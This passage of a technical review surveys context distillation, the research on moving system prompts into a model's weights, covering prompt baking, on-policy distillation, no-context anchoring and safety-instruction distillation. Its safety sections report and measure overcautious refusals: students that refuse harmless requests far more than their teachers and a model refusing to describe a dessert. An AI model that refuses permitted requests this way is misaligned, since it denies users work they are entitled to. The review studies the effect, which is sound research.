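The bar marks a copy of the student's current weights that training treats as fixed. Ordinary baking uses the original model with the prompt as a fixed teacher, while pursuit uses the latest student with the prompt, so the target moves each time the student gets closer. Pursuit raised accuracy on instruction-following tasks by 15 to 40% over the prompted original, though the researchers describe these results as preliminary. In the dialogue test, pursued models also kept their personas nearly constant and stronger than those of the prompted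 models.

This loop needs the prompt because a student that trains on its own unprompted outputs already matches its teacher, so on average it has nothing to learn. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* by giving models traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then training each generation on the previous one's outputs. With ordinary fine-tuning, the traits mostly stayed level or faded. The trait strengthened in 12 of the 270 runs in which models wrote and trained on documents. Traits grew reliably only under a method that, like pursuit, pushes the model in one direction by design. It rewarded the latest model's replies over the original model's, and each round continued from the last round's weights.

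Developers can also strengthen a prompt without training. Classifier-free guidance, which Li and colleagues tested as a remedy for fading, runs the model with and without the system prompt s and exaggerates the difference:

$$\log \hat p(w \mid s) = \log p(w) + \alpha\,\big(\log p(w \mid s) - \log p(w)\big)$$

Here w is the next token, given the conversation so far, and the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. At α = 1 this is ordinary prompting. At α = 2 the prompt counts double. Re-prompting a perfectly baked model would give the same result if the prompt affected it as it affected the original. Li and colleagues found that guidance worked very well in the first round and poorly later on. All three methods they compared improved stability but lost some accuracy on a test of general knowledge.

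Bhargava and colleagues checked baked models for lost skills but report no such check on pursued models. Results from Roe and colleagues suggest that one would be worth doing. When their fine-tuning did strengthen a trait, the text usually became less coherent, and one model meant to be optimistic ended up repeating lucky emojis.

### When the copy exceeds the original

If the prompted model is the standard, a pursued model is not a faithful copy, but this objection seems pedantic for some prompts. The task of reversing the order of words has a right answer, so a model that gets it right more often than the prompted original follows the prompt better. Replying in French is similar. Such instructions make up a good part of the test set, which relies on programs to score each reply.

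"Always sad" has no right answer of this kind, because it doesn't specify how sad the model should be. Likewise, an instruction to protect people from wrong doses doesn't specify how much caution is enough. A developer who tried such a prompt and kept it was presumably content with how the prompted model behaved, but that doesn't show they would want a model that goes further.

Making a goal stronger can also change its scope. In the invented dosing example, the prompted model refused 90% of ordinary users but only 40% of those who said they were doctors. Suppose that without the prompt it refused doctors 5% of the time. The prompt then multiplies the odds of refusing a doctor by about 12.7, and the odds of refusing anyone else by 36, as before. If it has the same effect on each group a second time, the model refuses doctors 89% of the time (odds of about 8.4 to 1) and everyone else 99.7%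 of the time (324 to 1). The strengthened model therefore treats the two groups almost alike, although the prompted model treated them very differently. Real prompts may not multiply the odds so consistently, but because probabilities can't exceed 100%, repeatedly strengthening a goal will tend to remove any exception that was only a difference of degree in the teacher.

Bhargava and colleagues describe a prompt as picking out a direction in weight space, which suggests that a goal is a direction and its strength is a separate matter. On that view, the half-baked, baked and pursued models share one goal and differ in how strong it is. This is a reasonable way to describe sadness, but it leaves out too much for a rule with exceptions, because an operator needs to know whom the model will refuse, not only that it tends to refuse.

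The loss for pursuit reaches zero when adding the prompt no longer changes the model's behaviour. That could mean the model already follows the prompt completely or that it has learned to ignore it.

### Computing the weight change directly

Baking finds its adapter by trial and correction. A group at Google Research has tried to calculate the weight change instead. The idea rests on a theorem by Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*. A transformer, the usual design for language models, is a stack of blocks. In each block an attention layer gathers information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network with weight matrix W processes the result. Say that for some token the attention layer outputs the vector a without the prompt and a + δ with it. Adding the matrix

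$$\Delta = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}$$

to W reproduces the prompt's effect exactly, because (W + Δ)a = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ). Of all the matrices that do this, Δ makes the smallest change to W. (The formula for real models also has to allow for connections that bypass the attention layer.)

However, a and δ differ for every token, so Δ does too. Replacing a prompt exactly therefore requires a new weight change at each token, which can't be stored as a finished model. Dherin and colleagues worked mainly with transformers that learn linear functions. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theorem and leaves studying these changes in language models to future work.

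Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, look for one compromise that serves all tokens. They run the model over a few examples with and without the prompt, collect aᵢ and δᵢ for each token i, and choose the matrix M that minimizes the total squared error Σ‖Maᵢ − Wδᵢ‖². This is ordinary linear regression, with the solution

$$\Delta = \Big(\sum_i W\delta_i a_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i a_i a_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

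They pair this "thought matrix" with a "thought vector", the average of the δᵢ, which shifts the block's output. They patch one layer at a time and rerun the model after each patch, because changing one layer alters the inputs to the next. The inverse exists only if the aᵢ point in enough different directions, so with few examples the calculation needs an approximation or a penalty on large changes.

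On Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, ten examples were enough for the patched model to add or multiply three single-digit numbers without an instruction as accurately as the prompted model. A patch for rewriting toxic sentences reduced toxic outputs to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% with the prompt, but the rewrites kept less of the original meaning. The patched model translated French words into English correctly 93% of the time, compared with 97% for the prompted model. It did much worse at naming capitals, with 48% correct compared with 79%.

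The clearest limit appeared when Mazzawi and colleagues patched in made-up dictionaries. With 32 entries, the patched model recalled 91% of them when the question used one of the phrasings used to calculate the patch, but only 42.7% when the question was reworded. With four entries, recall fell from 100% to 83%. The patch had tied the information to particular sentences, much as a student trained on too narrow a pool learns a rule for that pool only. Mazzawi and colleagues blame overfitting and hope better regularization will help.

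The tests also covered only the kind of input each patch was made for. A multiplication patch stays in the weights when the user asks for something else, so the model might multiply three numbers that are meant as a date. A prompted model could use the wording of its instruction to judge whether multiplying makes sense, but the patched model has only a correction averaged over ten example problems.

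## On-policy context distillation and the return of the prompt (2026)

Bhargava and colleagues trained each baked model on replies that the prompted model had written. In use, a baked model continues its own replies, which can contain mistakes that the prompted model's replies never did. In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft addressed this problem by having the model being trained write the training text. Four months later, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, trained models this way and then gave them their prompts back. Accuracy fell in 8 of 14 cases, the opposite of what Bhargava and colleagues had reported.

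### Letting the student write

Suppose a distilled dosing model begins a reply with "The usual adult dose is". The prompted teacher hardly ever begins that way, so its replies give the student almost no examples of how to continue. The student will probably give the number, as the original model would have. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and it gets worse as replies get longer. If a student has a 1% chance of diverging from the teacher at each token, its chance of getting through 100 tokens without diverging is 37%, and through 300 tokens it is 5%.

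In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues train the student on its own replies, which is what "on-policy" means. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw an input x and the prompt c from the training data.
2. Have the student write a complete reply y to x, without c.
3. Run the teacher on c, x and y together, and record its next-token probabilities at each position in y.
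4. Compare these with the student's probabilities at the same positions, and adjust the student's weights to bring them closer.

The teacher only scores text that the student has written. If the student has written "The usual adult dose is", the teacher's input still includes the rule against giving doses, so the teacher should assign a higher probability to a continuation such as "printed on the label" than to a number. This trains the student to recover from its own bad starts.

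The loss is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim D,\;y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where p_T is the teacher, |y| is the length of the reply and y_{<t} is the part of it before position t. To save computation, Ye and colleagues sum only over the 256 tokens that the student considers most probable. The loss differs from the one for baking in two ways. The student writes y, and the student's distribution comes first inside the KL divergence, which makes this the reverse KL.

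### Forward and reverse KL

Forward KL weights each possible token by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalizes a student that gives too little probability to tokens the teacher often produces. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so it penalizes the student for producing tokens the teacher wouldn't, and very little for leaving tokens out. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes forward KL as mode-covering and reverse KL as mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in the distribution.

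For an invented example with two modes, suppose the prompted model handles dosing questions in two ways equally often. It either sends the person to a pharmacist or asks them to read out the label. One time in fifty it muddles the two, asking for the label and then guessing a dose. A student that can't copy this exactly might end up in one of two states:

| | Pharmacist | Label | Muddled | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
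|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49% | 49% | 2% | | |
| Student that spreads | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Student that commits | 96% | 2% | 2% | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL favours the student that keeps both of the teacher's approaches, even though 40% of its replies are muddled, while reverse KL favours the student that nearly always sends people to a pharmacist. The direction wouldn't matter if the student could match the teacher perfectly, because both divergences would reach zero, but training usually stops short of that.

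The direction of the KL divergence also affects which errors in copying a goal are penalized lightly. In the original dosing example, the teacher refused 90% of the time, and a student that always refused had an infinite forward loss. Its reverse loss is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105 nats. Reverse KL therefore does little to stop a student from turning a strong tendency into an absolute rule. That is desirable if the teacher answered the other 10% of the time by mistake, but not if those answers were exceptions for people with a good reason to ask.

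Developers can choose the direction of the KL divergence and the source of y separately. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) sets out an on-policy and an off-policy loss that both use forward KL and differ only in the source of y. Ye and colleagues changed both at once, so when their method beats the older one, it is unclear which change is responsible. The labels "mode-covering" and "mode-seeking" also simplify what happens in practice. According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), one group found reverse KL 2.45 points better on average in matched comparisons on mathematics, but in one setting it also made the replies much longer.

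### Results with system prompts

Ye and colleagues distilled system prompts for two tasks, answering multiple-choice medical questions and judging whether a statement is hateful or otherwise breaks safety standards. Other researchers' software had already optimized the prompts for these tasks. The medical prompt for the Llama models contains no medical facts. It describes a knowledgeable, analytical assistant that weighs the options and explains its reasoning. These are the percentages of correct answers:

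| Model and task | No prompt | Prompted | Distilled off-policy | Distilled on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

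On-policy training did better in five of the six rows. With about 500 test questions per task, the gaps of one or two points could be due to chance, but the gaps of four or five points on the medical questions are less likely to be.

Every distilled model also beat the prompted model it was learning to imitate, whereas a perfect copy would only have matched it. Ye and colleagues attribute a similar result in their mathematics and game experiments to the extra problems that the student sees in training. Higher accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the student has absorbed this particular prompt. In an experiment described in the survey, researchers swapped the teacher's worked solution for an unrelated one, and the gains from forward KL didn't depend on having the right one. The safety row for Llama-3.2-3B suggests another source of gains. Without a prompt, the model scored 30.7% on yes-or-no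 questions, which is worse than chance, perhaps because many replies weren't in the answer format that the prompt specifies. A student could then improve its score by learning the format, without learning anything about judging hateful statements.

Ye and colleagues normally keep the teacher's weights fixed. They also tried updating the teacher along with the student, much as in prompt pursuit, but with reverse KL and text generated by the student. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, the student won 18.8% of games with a moving teacher and 53.9% with a fixed one. On medical questions, the scores were 50.0% and 56.8%, respectively. Some runs with a moving teacher diverged, so the gains from prompt pursuit may depend on other details of the method.

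### Effects on other abilities

On-policy training did less damage than off-policy training outside the training task. Ye and colleagues distilled the safety prompt from a 7B Qwen model into a 3B one. On medical questions, the 3B model kept about its original accuracy and scored roughly four points higher than the off-policy student. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a small grid without falling into a hole. Its score on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, was 67.3% before training, 67.1% after on-policy distillation and 65.1% after off-policy distillation. One plausible reason is that the student's own text is already typical of the model, so learning from it requires smaller changes.

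The protection is only partial. When Wang and colleagues distilled the medical prompt into Llama-3.1-8B with the same method, the model became substantially worse at the safety task as training went on. Distilling documents can cause similar harm. In *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) distilled each document into its own LoRA adapter. Leaving an adapter on while a 7B model answered unrelated common-sense questions cut its accuracy from 85% to 72%. They reduced such damage by switching the adapter off whenever the model was very uncertain about the first token of its reply, which suggested that the document was irrelevant to the question.

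On-policy training also has a weakness that off-policy training lacks, because the teacher can only correct what the student writes. In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted mathematics problems by how often the untrained student solved them. On problems it solved more than 60% of the time, the student learned more from the teacher's extra context through on-policy distillation than through off-policy distillation. On problems it failed in all 128 attempts, the student learned very little through on-policy distillation but still improved a lot through off-policy distillation.

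Hao and colleagues then taught models invented facts, such as the name of a fictional person's coach, with answers from 4 to 32 tokens long. Off-policy students learned answers of every length quickly. On-policy students learned the short answers first and the long ones last, because a student has to produce the start of an answer before the teacher can correct what follows. This matters for a prompt that asks for something out of character. The dosing model already refused 20% of the time without its prompt, so the teacher would have refusals to reinforce. With a persona whose manner of speech the model never uses unprompted, the teacher would have much less to reinforce. Hao and colleagues propose a compromise in which the teacher rewrites only the part of the student's reply that went wrong.

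### Giving the prompt back

Wang and colleagues tested on-policy students with and without their original prompts. Their 14 configurations pair six models with five tasks: the medical and safety questions, FrozenLake, Sokoban and mathematics. For the games, the prompt contains rules and tips, and for mathematics it contains general advice, such as checking the answer. Besides accuracy, they measured harm, the share of answers that are right without the prompt and become wrong with it. Some of the results, in percentages, were:

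| Model and task | Original | Original, prompted | Distilled | Distilled, prompt returned | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 60.0 | 73.2 | 74.8 | 65.3 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 51.4 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 63.8 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, medical | 71.2 | 71.4 | 69.3 | 70.4 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 65.6 | 75.8 | 63.8 | 52.6 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B taught by 4B, FrozenLake | 0.0 | 10.9 | 73.4 | 86.5 | 5.6 |
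| Qwen3-1.7B taught by 4B, Sokoban | 27.3 | 27.3 | 51.0 | 32.8 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 60.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 | 61.6 | 15.9 |

After distillation, Llama-3.2-3B answered medical questions less accurately with the prompt than without it. The prompt had raised the original model's accuracy from 60.0% to 73.2%. The distilled model reached 74.8% without the prompt but fell to 65.3% with it, below the original model's score with the same prompt. On a test of 500 questions, the distilled model gets about 374 right without the prompt. Adding the prompt turns about 59 of these wrong and corrects only about 11 others. An operator who kept the old system prompt would therefore lose most of the benefit of distillation.

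Wang and colleagues call this context-induced degradation, and they count 8 of the 14 configurations as cases of it. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points in four of the eight and by about two points or less in the other four, with a drop of only 0.1 on mathematics. In the remaining six configurations, the prompt either still helped or made little difference.

Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. Returning the prompt to Qwen2.5-7B raised its medical score by almost five points, yet 11.8% of its previously right answers became wrong. The harm figures for mathematics and games need more caution because the models chose tokens partly at random on those tasks. Even without a prompt, two runs of the same model would disagree on some problems, and this would count as harm. On the medical and safety questions, the models always chose the most probable token, so randomness can't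 explain those reversals.

On FrozenLake, the effect of returning the prompt varied with the student model and the length of training. When Qwen3-4B learned from a prompted copy of itself, returning the prompt cut its win rate from 63.8% to 52.6%. This model had won 65.6% of games before training, so distillation hadn't helped it either. When the same teacher trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, returning the prompt raised the student's win rate from 73.4% to 86.5%, above the teacher's 75.8%. That benefit appeared only later in training. After 20 to 30 steps, returning the prompt still turned about 70% of the smaller student's wins into losses.

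### No-context anchoring

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss, which has no term for the student's replies when it is given the prompt. The student uses the same weights with and without the prompt, so each update that improves its unprompted replies also changes its prompted ones, and nothing controls the direction of that change. When degradation occurred, accuracy without the prompt rose during training while accuracy with the prompt stagnated or fell.

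Wang and colleagues tried the obvious fix, which is to train the student to match the teacher both with and without the prompt. When they did this with Llama-3.1-8B on the medical questions, its accuracy with the prompt fell to about 66% after ten steps before recovering, and its accuracy without the prompt improved more slowly than under any other method they tried. They suspect that the prompted and unprompted versions of the student settled on different modes of the teacher. In the two-mode example, a student might ask for the label when it has the prompt and send people to a pharmacist when it doesn't. Both versions would be fairly close to the teacher in reverse KL, but they would rarely agree with each other.

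Their remedy, no-context anchoring (NCA), compares the two versions of the student directly:

$$L = L_{\text{on-policy}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{sg}[p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)]\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)$$

The first term is the standard on-policy loss, and β, usually 0.5, sets the weight of the second. The stop-gradient, sg, makes training treat the unprompted reply as a fixed target and move only the prompted reply towards it. Without the stop-gradient, NCA lost most of its benefit. The method reuses the replies the student has already generated, so each training step needs only one more pass through the model.

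The second term also limits how much returning the prompt can change the model's behavior. If the KL divergence between the two versions is K nats on average, returning the prompt can change the probability of any outcome, such as a right answer or a refusal to give a dose, by at most √(K/2), averaged over inputs. With K = 0.02, the limit is 10 percentage points. Like the rest of the loss, this limit covers only inputs similar to those in D.

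NCA reduced harm in 12 of the 14 configurations, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 points. It also raised the share of answers that were right both with and without the prompt by 5.3 points. For Llama-3.2-3B on medical questions, harm fell from 15.7% to 1.6%. The model scored 74.7% without the prompt and 75.3% with it. On Sokoban, the 1.7B student's win rate with the prompt rose from 32.8% to 53.6%.

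Anchoring relies on the prompt having become redundant, so it lowers performance with the prompt when the student has not learned everything the prompt offers. On FrozenLake, for example, it cut the 1.7B student's win rate with the prompt from 86.5% to 70.1%, and raised its win rate without the prompt by only 1.1 points. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in an agent that retrieves lessons from past episodes. Distilling the behaviour of a teacher with these lessons added one percentage point over a control, while giving the lessons to a student with fixed weights added 34. The paper's explanation is that weights can hold a correction that applies on average, but advice that depends on the situation works better in the context.

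NCA might also weaken an operator's control, because operators often edit their prompts and NCA trains a model to reply as if the system prompt weren't there. A model that has learned to disregard "do not give doses" might also give less weight to "do not give doses, except to hospital staff". Wang and colleagues put back only the original prompts, so their results don't show whether this happens.

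To see what anchoring changes inside a model, one experiment compared Qwen3-4B's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, with and without the prompt on 16 Sokoban positions. In the original model, the two sets diverged from the middle layers onwards. On-policy distillation narrowed the gap, and NCA almost closed it, with a cosine similarity above about 0.997 in every layer (1 means that the states point in the same direction). This rules out a model that processes the prompt very differently and happens to arrive at the same answer, but a model that ignored its prompt would score just as high.

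All of these experiments used one training run per configuration, so the smaller differences may not replicate. The tasks also have right answers. None of the prompts gives the model a persona or instructs it to protect anyone, and the safety task involves labelling other people's statements rather than refusing requests. Restoring the prompt may have a different effect when the model has been trained on a value or a persona.

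### Why prompt baking found the opposite

Bhargava and colleagues used a loss that also doesn't constrain the student's behavior when the prompt is returned, yet their re-prompted models often did better than the prompted original. The missing constraint therefore explains why returning a prompt can have unexpected effects, but not why those effects were mostly good in one set of experiments and often bad in the other.

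The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Bhargava and colleagues highlight gains from re-prompting on three of their six academic benchmarks, two in mathematics and one in programming. The other three are multiple-choice tests, as are the medical questions on which Llama-3.2-3B did badly.

The two groups also measured different things, and a prompt can become stronger while making a model less accurate. Bhargava and colleagues mostly tested instructions for which more is better, such as replying in a certain style. The medical prompt asks for a careful analysis of the options and a structured rationale, and a model that does this twice as intensely may reason its way from a right answer to a wrong one, or exceed the 512-token limit on replies. If so, returning the prompt amplifies the behaviour in both sets of experiments but lowers accuracy only on Wang's tasks. This explanation fits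 the mildest case, Qwen3-8B, where the harm was only 3.7%. Its medical prompt was just "You are a helpful assistant", which leaves little to amplify.

The training methods could also account for the difference. Baking uses forward KL on the teacher's text, which pushes the student to keep all of the teacher's ways of answering. On-policy distillation with reverse KL lets the student settle on one, and adding the prompt back may then push it towards another. Wang and colleagues have some indirect evidence that the direction of the KL matters. When they used reverse KL in the anchoring term, accuracy declined after about 30 steps and ended below that of plain on-policy distillation, both with and without the prompt.

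Baking also trains only a LoRA adapter, while Wang and colleagues updated every weight in the model. Bhargava and colleagues argue that baked weights stay close to the originals, which may preserve the model's normal response to prompts. Updating every weight can disturb that response more. The length of training can also reverse the result, as it did for the FrozenLake student that recovered after step 30.

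I would put most weight on the difference in what the groups measured, since it needs no special assumption about either method.

The researchers could test the alternatives by baking the medical prompt into the same Llama model with each loss, with and without an adapter. They would need to record both how closely the replies follow the prompt and how many are correct.

### Matching outputs and matching hidden states

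All the losses so far compare only the models' outputs. Two groups have compared the internals of a model that has instructions or examples in its prompt with those of a model that has them in its weights.

*SADA* (Gao, Wang et al., 2026) studies systems that convert a context into an adapter in a single pass. A second network, trained in advance, produces the adapter's weights, so each new context needs no training run. The paper compares the hidden states of one such system, StreamAdapter, with those of the same model given the full context in its input. The two stayed close when StreamAdapter answered correctly, but diverged sharply in the deeper layers when it answered wrongly. The paper concludes that training on outputs alone is not enough, because an adapter can match the outputs while its deeper layers diverge, and then fail on problems that need long chains of reasoning.

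That comparison shows only that drift and errors occur together. The paper's own system, SADA, adds a term to the loss that penalizes differences in hidden states. When this term was removed, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8% on familiar kinds of task and from 57.2% to 56.3% on new ones. These drops are small, so drift seems to account for only a small share of such adapters' errors.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), in *IA2*, found larger effects with ordinary fine-tuning. They gave models a few worked examples, either in the prompt or as training data. The two methods could produce similar outputs, but the models' internal activations differed, most of all in the middle layers. They then trained models to reproduce the prompted model's activations before fine-tuning them on the answers. When the task was to judge the sentiment of film reviews from four examples, this raised accuracy from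 65% to 90%, compared with 85% for the prompted model. It also made the models' confidence match their accuracy more closely. The examples were the same in each case, so the prompted model's activations contained useful information that the answers alone did not.

Even with state matching, SADA loses detail. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, a small Qwen model scored 42.4 with the passages in its input and 23.9 with SADA. The drop was smaller for summaries of government reports, from 26.0 to 19.1. Gao and colleagues describe the adapter as lossy compression that keeps the general meaning but weakens exact names and the links between them. If policies are compressed in the same way, a model could keep the general aim of avoiding wrong doses but lose the exemption for health professionals.

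Wang and colleagues got the 0.997 similarity under NCA by comparing the student with itself, with and without the prompt. Gao and colleagues compared the model that has lost its context with the model that still has it, which is the relevant test of whether a goal has transferred. A student could score almost perfectly on the first comparison and still work quite differently from its teacher.

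## Safety instructions moved from the prompt into the weights

Safety instructions are harder to distill than prompts for exam questions, because the model has to refuse some requests and answer others that look similar. Developers distill them partly because they hope a rule in the weights will hold up better than a rule in the prompt under attacks and in long conversations. The evidence is stronger for long conversations than for attacks, and most methods also make models refuse harmless requests more often.

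### Llama 2's safety preambles

Meta used context distillation as one of three safety techniques for Llama 2-Chat, along with training on safe example answers and RLHF. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how the developers collected requests written to provoke harmful answers and put a preamble such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of each. They then fine-tuned the model on the answers it gave, with the preamble removed from the requests.

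Some preambles were more specific. Annotators had labelled requests by type of risk, so a preamble could name the type and give a template for the answer, such as refusing, explaining why and suggesting a legal alternative. These answers scored higher on Meta's safety reward model, which predicts which replies people will judge safe. The student's input didn't include the label, so the student had to learn to recognize the type of request as well as how to answer it.

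Distillation also made some answers worse. When asked whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because its members are fat and lazy, the model without distillation explained that the symbol came from a nineteenth-century cartoonist. With distillation, it warned against stereotypes and did not explain the symbol. Meta found that distillation mostly hurt answers that were already good, so it kept a distilled answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original. Meta also left ordinary requests out of the procedure, because including them led to more refusals of harmless requests.

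The filter would keep even a useless reply if that reply scored higher on safety than the original. In another of Meta's experiments, a model refused to describe the taste of a dessert called "sex in a pan", and the refusal scored 0.92 for safety but only 0.07 for helpfulness.

Meta gives examples of the vague answers but doesn't report how often they occur. Its figures for false refusals come from an experiment that varied the amount of safety data in training, so they don't measure the effect of distillation. With more safety data, false refusals rose from 0.006% to 0.05% on ordinary requests. On 210 harmless requests chosen to look dangerous, they rose from 15% to 27%.

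According to *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), Meta ran all its evaluations of Llama 2-Chat with a safety prompt in place to improve the results further, and later released that prompt as the default. The safety scores therefore reflect both the prompt and the distillation, so we can't tell from them how well the distilled instructions work without a prompt.

### On-policy safety distillation

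Safety training often reduces a model's reasoning ability, a loss that researchers call the safety tax. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this loss with on-policy training, in which the student model is trained on text it writes itself.

Their teacher is a frozen copy of the original model, and its prompt depends on whether the training data labels the request harmful or harmless. For a harmful request, the prompt identifies it as harmful and allows only a brief refusal, with no safer version and no discussion of the topic. For a harmless request, the prompt identifies it as safe and forbids refusing. Nobody could deploy this pair of prompts, because real requests arrive without labels. The student has to learn from 40,000 labelled requests how to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones,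 which neither prompt explains.

To find a good refusal prompt, Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidates that varied in strictness, length and framing. They ranked them by flip rate, the share of harmful requests for which adding the prompt changes the original model's answer from unsafe to safe. On Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, a mild one-line prompt had a flip rate of 11%, and the strict prompt they chose had a flip rate of 77.5%.

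Prompts with higher flip rates also produced safer students. In small training runs, Qwen3-0.6B gave harmful answers to 73% of requests from a standard test set after training with the mild prompt, compared with 5% after training with the strict one. False refusals also rose in the appendix results, although Fu and colleagues report no corresponding increase. On one set of harmless requests, the same model refused 0.3% after training with the mild prompt and about 24% after training with the strict one. The 24% figure varied widely with the amount of harmless data in training, but the other two models they tested also refused more after training with the strict prompt.

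*ThinkSafe* (2026), an earlier method that trains on saved answers, also depends on the wording of the prompt. Prompts that asked the model to examine the risks or intent of a request before refusing produced less safe student models than a plain instruction to refuse. Blunt prompts therefore seem to transfer best, which is a drawback for a developer who wants the model to weigh each case.

Fu and colleagues compared their method with ThinkSafe and with SafeChain, which is ordinary safety fine-tuning on a larger model's answers. The table shows some of the results in percentages. The last column is the average score on five tests of mathematics, science and programming.

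| Model | Safety training | Harmful answers | False refusals | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 49.2 | 0.2 | 71.4 |
| | SafeChain | 40.5 | 1.3 | 66.3 |
| | ThinkSafe | 13.8 | 4.6 | 67.8 |
| | On-policy | 3.9 | 11.9 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 27.3 | 0.8 | 84.0 |
| | SafeChain | 34.0 | 0.8 | 84.3 |
| | ThinkSafe | 1.1 | 8.1 | 83.3 |
| | On-policy | 1.9 | 6.2 | 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | None | 73.3 | 0.7 | 61.2 |
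| | SafeChain | 51.1 | 2.6 | 59.8 |
| | ThinkSafe | 42.0 | 13.9 | 57.6 |
| | On-policy | 32.3 | 6.3 | 60.9 |

On-policy training mostly preserved reasoning. Scores changed by between -3.7 and +2.5 points from the original models, whereas SafeChain lowered the smallest model's score by 12.7 points. On-policy training beat ThinkSafe by an average of 3 points, but more than half of that advantage came from a single programming test.

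Four of the five models refused fewer harmless requests than they did with ThinkSafe. On-policy training may not be the reason, because Fu and colleagues prompted their teacher not to refuse harmless requests, while ThinkSafe's model had no such prompt. All five models still refused more harmless requests than they had before safety training.

### Why students refuse too much

Other safety fine-tuning can cause many more refusals of harmless requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-tuned versions of a 7B reasoning model. These versions refused 36% and 41% of harmless requests, compared with 1.6% for the original.

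A student can refuse harmless requests far more or far less often than its teacher. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions because the researchers had altered its internal activations to make it refuse, but the student trained on it did not refuse too much. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026), the teacher refused 17.5% of a set of harmless requests, and one student refused nearly all of them. That teacher was a larger model with no special prompt, but the loss caused the extra refusals, and a developer could choose the same loss for context distillation.

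The loss in question compares whole replies instead of single tokens. Strauss and colleagues prove that at each position it pulls the student towards an adjusted teacher,

$$\bar p_T(v) \propto p_T(v)\,e^{-K(v)}$$

where v is a possible next token and K(v) is the reverse KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's continuations after v. The loss therefore favours openings after which the two models already agree. Refusals are short and formulaic, so they probably agree closely on how to finish one.

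Suppose the teacher refuses 17.5% of the time, and the divergence is 1 nat after a refusal opening and 5 nats after a helpful one. The weights are then 0.175 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.064 for refusing and 0.825 × e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.006 for helping, so the student's target is to refuse about 92% of the time. Losses that compare the models token by token, including the one Fu and colleagues use, have no such term, and the students that Strauss and colleagues trained with these losses didn't have this problem.

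### Constitutional adapters

Fu and colleagues did not compare their students with a model that kept a safety prompt. *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) does compare prompts with changes inside the model, but it trains its adapters by ordinary next-token prediction rather than context distillation. Lowet and Kurzeja had Claude Opus 5 write roughly 18,000 advice conversations and stories in which an AI follows the principles of Claude's constitution, then trained a small LoRA adapter on this text. The training used no prompted copy of the student and no harmful requests.

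They trained a second adapter on similar documents about working carefully, which had no ethical content, and subtracted it from the first:

$$\Delta W = B_C A_C - B_K A_K$$

C marks the constitution adapter and K the control. The subtraction is meant to remove whatever both adapters learned about style and format. An operator can strengthen or weaken the defence while the model is running by multiplying ΔW by a number. Lowet and Kurzeja also built a version, which they call a steer, that adds vectors to the model's hidden states.

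They compared these with two system prompts, a short safety instruction and a summary of the constitution that runs to about 4,900 words. The prompts and the adapters differ in both content and location, so the comparison can show whether a defence that acts at every token lasts longer than one at the top of the text. It can't show whether a distilled copy of the safety instruction would have the same scope as the original.

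The adapters reduced the model's usefulness more than the prompt did. In three training runs on Qwen3.5-4B, false refusals on one test rose from 5% to between 12% and 40%, while the safety prompt raised them to 10%. Success on practical programming tasks fell from 46% to about 25% with the adapters and to 44% with the prompt.

### Robustness against attacks

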